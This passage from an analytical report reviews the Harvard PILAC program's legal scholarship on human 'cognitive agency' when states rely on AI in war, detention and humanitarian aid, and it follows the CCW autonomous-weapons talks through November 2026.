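Lewis considered each pathway arguably necessary but none sufficient. Public positions may be the most valuable because they can help form customary law, but they could also harden the disagreement. A government that benefits from ambiguity has little reason to publish its views, and the states most willing to follow the pathways probably already favor stricter rules.

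The evidence that the paper had an effect is weak. Etulain and colleagues called it the capstone of PILAC's research under the grant and reported that international nongovernmental organizations had adopted its framing. They did not name the organizations, and their source was an interview with Lewis.

### The preconditions for respecting the law

In a 2020 article for a Moscow law journal, Lewis began to work out what must be true before anyone can apply the rules of responsibility to AI in war. He developed the idea in a 2021 chapter on cyber operations and more fully in *On 'Responsible AI' in War* (Lewis 2022), written for a handbook on responsible AI. There he asked what people must be able to do for a state to respect international law when it uses an AI tool. He used "respect" to mean both following the law and making it possible to hold someone responsible for a violation.

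The chapter covers far more than autonomous weapons. One of its examples is a program that helped the United States schedule the transport of supplies and troops during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Another is Israel's reported use of algorithms to filter social media for signs of planned attacks, which led to more than 200 arrests. Lewis set out eight preconditions for a state that uses such a tool, or for an international organization such as NATO:

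1. Humans exercise and implement the law on the state's behalf.
2. They sufficiently understand how the tool performs and what effects it has in the specific circumstances, including how it depends on the people and machines around it.
3. They identify the law that applies to the state in relation to that use.
4. Before the use begins, they assess whether it would be lawful in the circumstances they expect. Only a use that passes may go ahead, and only under the conditions on which it passed.
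5. They impose the limits that the law requires, before and during the use, and adjust them if circumstances change materially. Where the law requires it, they must also be able to monitor, suspend or cancel the use.
6. Afterwards, they assess whether the use was lawful, which includes finding out who did what and whether the system performed as expected.
7. If they suspect a violation, they determine whether the conduct was the state's, whether it broke a rule and whether any circumstance excuses it.
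8. If there was an unexcused violation, they help to make the state bear responsibility, for example by ending the conduct or making reparation.

The fourth precondition requires more than a weapons review. A review might approve the mortar-hunting munition for open country, but Lewis's assessment would concern a particular valley on a particular day, and it might rule out the attack because a market had opened near an old launch site. If the market opened after the munition took off, the fifth precondition would require someone to narrow the search area or call off the attack.

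Six further preconditions apply to outsiders, such as another state's legal advisers or the judges of an international court. Humans must again be the ones who apply the law. They must be able to discover that the use took place, attribute it to a state, identify the applicable law, assess whether there was a violation, and help impose the consequences.

Under the five preconditions for the International Criminal Court, humans must apply the law, discover conduct attributable to a person, decide whether the court has jurisdiction, judge that person's guilt and ensure that any penalty is imposed. Lewis wrote that the absence of any item on the three lists "may be preclusive" of respect for the relevant law.

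Lewis qualified nearly every precondition with "arguably", and some of them are vague where an army would most need guidance. The second requires "sufficient" understanding, but Lewis did not specify how much is enough. Few pilots could explain the code in a guided missile, yet nobody considers missile strikes unlawful for that reason. A workable standard might be whether the operator can predict when the system is likely to fail.

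### The double black box

Lewis also warned of a "double black box", in which people "encase technical opacity in military secrecy". The inner box is the opaque software. The outer box is the armed force, which will not reveal what software it has or how it uses it. The phrase is now most closely associated with Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who wrote about detention algorithms for the 2019 blog series and made the phrase the title of a 2025 book. Lewis's footnote, however, refers to a 2020 UNIDIR study of predictability in military AI by Arthur Holland Michel.

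Lewis wrote that armed forces rarely disclose how they choose proxies for legal categories or how the parts of their systems depend on one another. They usually offer no more than a general statement that they follow the rules. This secrecy weakens the case for the technology, because outsiders cannot check American or Russian claims that autonomy protects civilians.

Opacity and secrecy affect different preconditions for lawful use. Opacity mainly hinders the state's own lawyers and commanders. If they cannot understand the software, they cannot reliably predict whether an attack will be lawful, set suitable limits or explain afterwards what went wrong. Secrecy hinders them less because they can obtain clearances, although a contractor may refuse to show them its code.

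For outsiders, secrecy most undermines the second and fifth preconditions on the list. They may see a destroyed house without learning that software helped to select it. They can often identify the state whose aircraft dropped the bomb and look up which treaties it has joined, but they cannot easily tell whether the attack was lawful, because that depends on what the commander knew and expected at the time. Without knowing whether it was, they have little basis for demanding reparation. A prosecutor in The Hague faces the same problem in proving intent or knowledge.

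Taken literally, the outsiders' list would therefore treat much ordinary military secrecy as an obstacle to respecting the law. That overstates a state's obligations, since no general rule of IHL requires it to show its targeting records to its rivals. The six preconditions make more sense as a description of what enforcement requires, because a state could obey every rule in secret without giving anyone else good grounds to believe it.

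### The premise that only humans apply the law

The first item on all three lists is that humans exercise and implement the law, and that states may not hand this function to artificial agents. The other items depend on this one, because if software could apply the law, a program's assessment of an attack's legality might be enough, with no person involved.

Lewis mostly assumed this premise. He wrote that the precondition was "premised on the notion" that existing law reserves the task to humans, and he cited two government documents in a footnote to support it. In one, a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, Switzerland said that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions and their protocols had states and individual humans in mind as the agents who would carry out the rules. The other, the US Defense Department's law of war manual, states that persons, not weapons, must comply with that law.

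The two documents support only the narrower claim that legal duties fall on people and states, and that a commander cannot escape them by blaming a machine. The drafters of 1949 thought of humans because they had no other kind of agent to consider, so their wording does not show that they meant to exclude machines. The American position is also compatible with letting software carry out much of an attack, as long as a person remains answerable for it.

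Gregor Noll, who lectured at PILAC on algorithmic warfare and whom Lewis cited, argued that such warfare may not be subject to law at all. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes that if states ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, the law should treat those weapons as agents of the state, much like its official organs. The state would then be legally responsible for what the weapons did, which could help victims when no individual had made a culpable mistake.

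That proposal conflicts with Lewis's premise less than it appears to, because it concerns who is responsible for a machine's conduct, whereas Lewis was asking who must make the legal judgments beforehand. A state could accept full responsibility for its weapons and still be required to have a person decide whether an attack would be excessive. To show that the law requires this, Lewis would have needed to examine what each rule requires of the person who carries it out, and PILAC did not publish a full argument of that kind until 2025.

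## Cognitive agency and its applications, 2023 to 2026

In *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), Lewis and Sweeney tried to supply that argument by asking what kind of thinking the law expects of people in war, whether or not they use AI. Hannah Sweeney was a graduate researcher at the program. The Swiss foreign ministry, which had also provided PILAC's seed money, helped fund the research, but Lewis and Sweeney alone are responsible for the views expressed. They cite government statements in support, including some from Switzerland.

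The program's researchers wrote about the obligations of states and mostly left war crimes aside. A commander can fail to exercise cognitive agency without having the intent that a prosecutor would need to prove for a war crime.

### The definition and the two premises

Cognitive agency is the "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" through which a person acting for a state carries out the thinking that a legal obligation requires. "Conscientious" means that the person is aware of the obligation, and "intentional" means that they intend to carry it out in good faith. The person must also ensure that someone or something performs each necessary mental task to a sufficient standard. Software could perform such a task if the law permits it.

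Unlike a civilian who has to think hard about whether to flee a bombardment, a commander who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage is carrying out a state's legal obligation. An officer who merely "rubber stamps" a computer's recommendation arguably does not exercise cognitive agency. The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's recommendations look like an example, but their length alone is not enough to show this, because an officer who had already studied a target for an hour might need only 20 seconds to confirm it.

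Lewis and Sweeney's first premise is that only humans can carry out a state's obligations under IHL. A state is an abstract entity that acts through people it authorizes, such as commanders and ministers. When states laid the foundations of the present law, they had no other way to act. Lewis and Sweeney infer that a state cannot meet an obligation by relying solely on a machine. They also argue that nobody could attribute a machine's conduct to the state without being able to trace it to an authorized person. Lewis had discussed this "responsibility gap" in a 2023 article on war crimes.

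Lewis and Sweeney looked for a state that expressly took the opposite view and found none. In 2024, ten states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, wrote that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Russia wrote that year that responsibility rests with the official who assigns an autonomous weapon its mission and orders its use. Governments that disagree about a treaty thus agree on this point. Some legal systems give rights or duties to things other than people, including companies, rivers and, in one Argentine case, a puma, but they found no AI system with a comparable status.

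The second premise is that the people who carry out these obligations must exercise cognitive agency. Lewis and Sweeney reason that every IHL obligation involves some mental tasks, and that someone must attend to them knowingly and in good faith. They deduce this from how the law is supposed to work. They acknowledge that "cognitive agency" is not a recognized legal term, but maintain that they are describing existing law in new words, not proposing a policy.

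The word "arguably" appears 27 times in the paper, not counting headings, and it qualifies both premises. That caution is reasonable for a theory that no court has adopted, but readers can't easily tell which steps are meant to be strong. The paper's best textual evidence is probably in Additional Protocol I, which addresses some of its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that plainly refers to people.

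### A proportionality decision, task by task

Lewis and Sweeney break the rule of proportionality into eight mental tasks. They do not say which tasks a commander may leave to AI, so the answers below are inferences from their definition.

Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on a workshop where the enemy repairs drones. People live in the apartments next door. A decision-support system combines phone signals, aerial images and maps, and recommends a strike at 2 a.m.

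1. *Gather information about civilians.* The commander could take much of this from the system, which detects 10 phones in the apartments at night and reports 10 residents. If a third of the residents are children without phones, however, the true number is 15.
2. *Gather information about civilian objects.* Software can find homes and water pipes on maps faster than staff can. Someone still needs to ask about recent changes, such as a clinic that moved in last week.
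3. *Gather information about the military advantage and evaluate it.* The system could count the drones that enter and leave the workshop. The value of stopping them depends partly on the commander's own plans, which the system may not have.
4. *Consider whether the information is good enough.* The system can report how confident it is, but it should not be the only check on itself. A commander who knows that phone signals miss children could send an aircraft to look again.
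5. *Estimate the harm.* Software may well calculate the effects of a blast better than an officer can. It might predict nine deaths from a large bomb and three from a small one. Both figures would be too low if it had assumed 10 residents.
6. *Judge what harm would be excessive.* This is the hardest task to hand over. An army might program a limit of five civilian deaths for any drone workshop, and the officer who chose the limit could claim to have made the judgment in advance. But that officer could not have known what this workshop would be worth on this particular night.
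7. *Compare the harm with the advantage.* The system could display the two side by side. If it displays only the word "proportionate", the commander cannot see what value judgment it has applied.
8. *Refrain from an excessive attack.* The system could warn the commander or block the strike. The commander also needs enough time and authority to reject a recommendation to attack.

Lewis and Sweeney count the value judgment in the sixth task as part of cognitive agency, though they considered treating it as a separate kind of moral agency. A commander who understands the facts but never asks whether the deaths would be excessive therefore falls short of exercising cognitive agency.

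The eighth task raises a problem for their second premise. If the software cancels the strike without any officer thinking about it, the state has not attacked anyone, and it is hard to say which rule it has broken. The claim that every obligation requires a conscious operation of mind is therefore more convincing for attacks that go ahead than for attacks that never happen.

Under the framework, states decide how far people may rely on AI for each task. It anticipates that some governments will reserve all the tasks for humans and that others will allow extensive reliance under certain conditions. This makes the framework easy for governments to accept, but a government could agree with both premises and change very little about how its forces use AI.

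### Detaining civilians

The other example comes from the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. A country at war may intern certain foreign civilians on its territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Officials must define what counts as a threat to security, determine whether the convention protects the person, and gather information. They must then determine whether the person is engaged in spying or sabotage, belongs to a group that aims to cause disturbances, or is otherwise a serious danger. Finally, they must decide whether internment is absolutely necessary and reconsider that decision at least twice a year.

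A program that scores detainees for risk could help to gather and sort the information. But a high score may only mean that a man resembles people who were dangerous in the past, and the officials must decide about him as an individual. At the periodic review, rerunning the same program on the same data would probably produce the same score without anyone reconsidering the case. To meet the obligation to review, an official would have to look for what has changed, such as the breakup of the group to which the man supposedly belonged.

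### Whether attribution needs a human mind

The argument from attribution is open to a serious objection. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) discuss cyber weapons that act without human approval. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. They argue that if a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution "does not turn on who or what executed the action".

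By the same reasoning, a state would be responsible for its army's drone even if no person had considered the particular target. The responsibility gap that worries Lewis and Sweeney would not arise when a state's own forces use the weapon, which is the most common case.

Lewis and Sweeney partly reply in a footnote that quotes the commission's commentary, under which a state acts only when a person or group does something or fails to do it. On that view, a machine's conduct counts as the state's only because a person decided to build it, buy it or switch it on. This supports only a weak form of the first premise, because the officer who launched the drone would satisfy the requirement even without considering proportionality.

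A better reply is that attribution does not settle whether a state has complied with IHL. A state could be fully responsible for a drone strike and still have broken the rule on precautions, because nobody who planned the attack assessed the expected harm. The case for cognitive agency would then rest on the wording and purpose of each rule, which is a stronger basis than attribution. But lawyers would have to make that case one rule at a time, and Lewis and Sweeney do so for only two rules.

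### Whether more accurate machines would change the answer

Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that people are poor at targeting because of bias, fear and anger. He suggested that autonomous weapons would lack these weaknesses and could follow IHL more closely. If he is right, insisting on a human operation of mind might lead to more civilian deaths.

Marta Bo disputed the comparison in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, published in May 2025. Armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors, so there is no clear benchmark to measure machines against. A weapon's accuracy in tests may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in a new place. People and machines also seldom work separately, since programmers and data labelers shape what the software recognizes, which then influences what officers decide. In Bo's view, Gospel and Lavender left people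 with a very limited cognitive role even though a human approved each strike.

In their exchange, neither Heller nor Bo mentions PILAC's paper. Heller wrote before it appeared, and Bo was concerned with criminal responsibility. Bo's description of Gospel and Lavender still supports PILAC's view that a human's presence alone is not enough. The lack of statistics is a weaker point against Heller, because without them nobody can show that people are more accurate either.

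Lewis and Sweeney anticipated the argument that machines might perform some mental tasks better than humans, and replied that it confuses performing a task with being the one who carries out the legal obligation. A commander could use software to identify the people in a building because it is more accurate, but would still be responsible for deciding whether its work was good enough. They also suggested that the law might sometimes require people to use AI, for example if well-tested software gave a fuller picture of where civilians were.

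This answers Heller as long as human involvement does no harm. His objection still applies if officers often overrule correct warnings, or if they need 10 seconds to approve a defensive shot that must be fired within two. But PILAC's claim is about what the law now requires. Evidence that machines did better without people would be a good reason for states to change the law, but it would not show that they had already changed it.

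### AI in humanitarian work

In July 2026 the program applied the framework to humanitarian aid in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba 2026). Lewis and Wiheba observed that aid organizations increasingly used AI to forecast displacement and plan deliveries, but that there were few public examples of states relying on it extensively for such work. They wanted government lawyers to think about the subject before there was pressure to buy the technology.

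They proposed that officials consider five things:

- the legal obligations and humanitarian aims involved;
- the mental tasks that those obligations require;
- the role that AI would play in the tasks;
- whether relying on AI would support or undermine the humanitarian purpose;
- whether a responsible person could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency.

In one example, fighting has displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and an officer coordinates relief with an impartial aid organization. The state is considering a machine-learning model that forecasts hunger, predicts where people will move and suggests delivery routes. The state must allow relief to pass rapidly and without obstruction, and the humanitarian aim is for relief to reach people in need impartially. The officer therefore has to assess need, judge which roads are safe, and recognize and protect relief workers.

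The officer might treat the model's forecast as background information, as a recommendation to follow unless there is a reason not to, or as the decision itself. The forecast could reveal a hungry town that everyone had overlooked, but it could also direct food away from a town that needs it. If the model estimates population from phone activity, for instance, a town whose phone mast has been destroyed might look empty. An aid worker who had recently been there would know that people still lived there, and the officer would need to be able to overrule the model on that basis.

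The fourth consideration goes further than the 2025 paper, because a use of AI could comply with the law and still make aid worse. For example, officials might meet every delivery deadline while giving less attention to people's circumstances. The fifth is as vague as the "sufficient" understanding in Lewis's 2022 preconditions. Lewis and Wiheba want the officer to understand the model's limits and challenge its results where necessary, but they do not say how often an officer must do so or what training would be enough.

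### Workshops with governments

PILAC began presenting the framework to diplomats soon after publishing it. On February 28, 2025, more than 90 diplomats from dozens of UN member and observer states attended a workshop at Egypt's mission to the UN in New York. PILAC organized it with the mission and the African Union's legal office, according to Harvard Law School. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, explained AI using cooking recipes. Modirzadeh and Lewis then taught the law on attacks, detention and responsibility, drawing extensively on the cognitive agency paper. Officials from Egypt, the Netherlands and the UN disarmament office described other international efforts.

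The choice of partners fits Modirzadeh's statement there that "all states make and interpret international law". A small foreign ministry may have no specialist in military AI, and a workshop introduces its diplomats to the subject. The attendance shows that diplomats were interested, though they may not have adopted the workshop's ideas.

On April 15, 2026, Lewis took part in an ICRC meeting in Kyiv on weapons reviews. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers discussed how to review weapons that many groups develop and modify, and whose software changes continually. HLS PILAC (2026) reported that Lewis stressed the need to explain, for each obligation, how human decision-makers continue to exercise sufficient cognitive agency when they use AI. He also introduced a "structured tool", still in development, to help lawyers, engineers and soldiers do this together. The tool could be more useful than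 the 2025 paper if it specifies what an officer should know or check before relying on a particular system.

### The Geneva talks after the 2026 review conference

In 2023, the states in the CCW gave their expert group a more specific task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in something weaker. According to a United Nations transcript, the presiding official at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the review conference said that the group had reached consensus on a set of elements.

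The conference opened in Geneva on November 16. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates from more than 120 states to move toward negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). He and the president of the ICRC had earlier called on states to finish negotiating one by the end of 2026, and delegates repeated that call at a meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign for a ban in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

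On November 21 the CCW conference agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The agreed elements give negotiators more to work with than they had in 2022, but the CCW still works by consensus.

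It is unclear whether PILAC's ideas have influenced these talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like cognitive agency, that phrase concerns what people must contribute when they use a machine. But the United States was using the term "human judgment" before PILAC began its work on algorithms, so the similarity is not good evidence of influence.

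The Geneva talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, while cognitive agency also applies to an officer who reads a target recommendation, reviews a detention or decides where to send food. Even if states reach an accord by 2028, they may have to work out separately how far people can rely on AI for those decisions.
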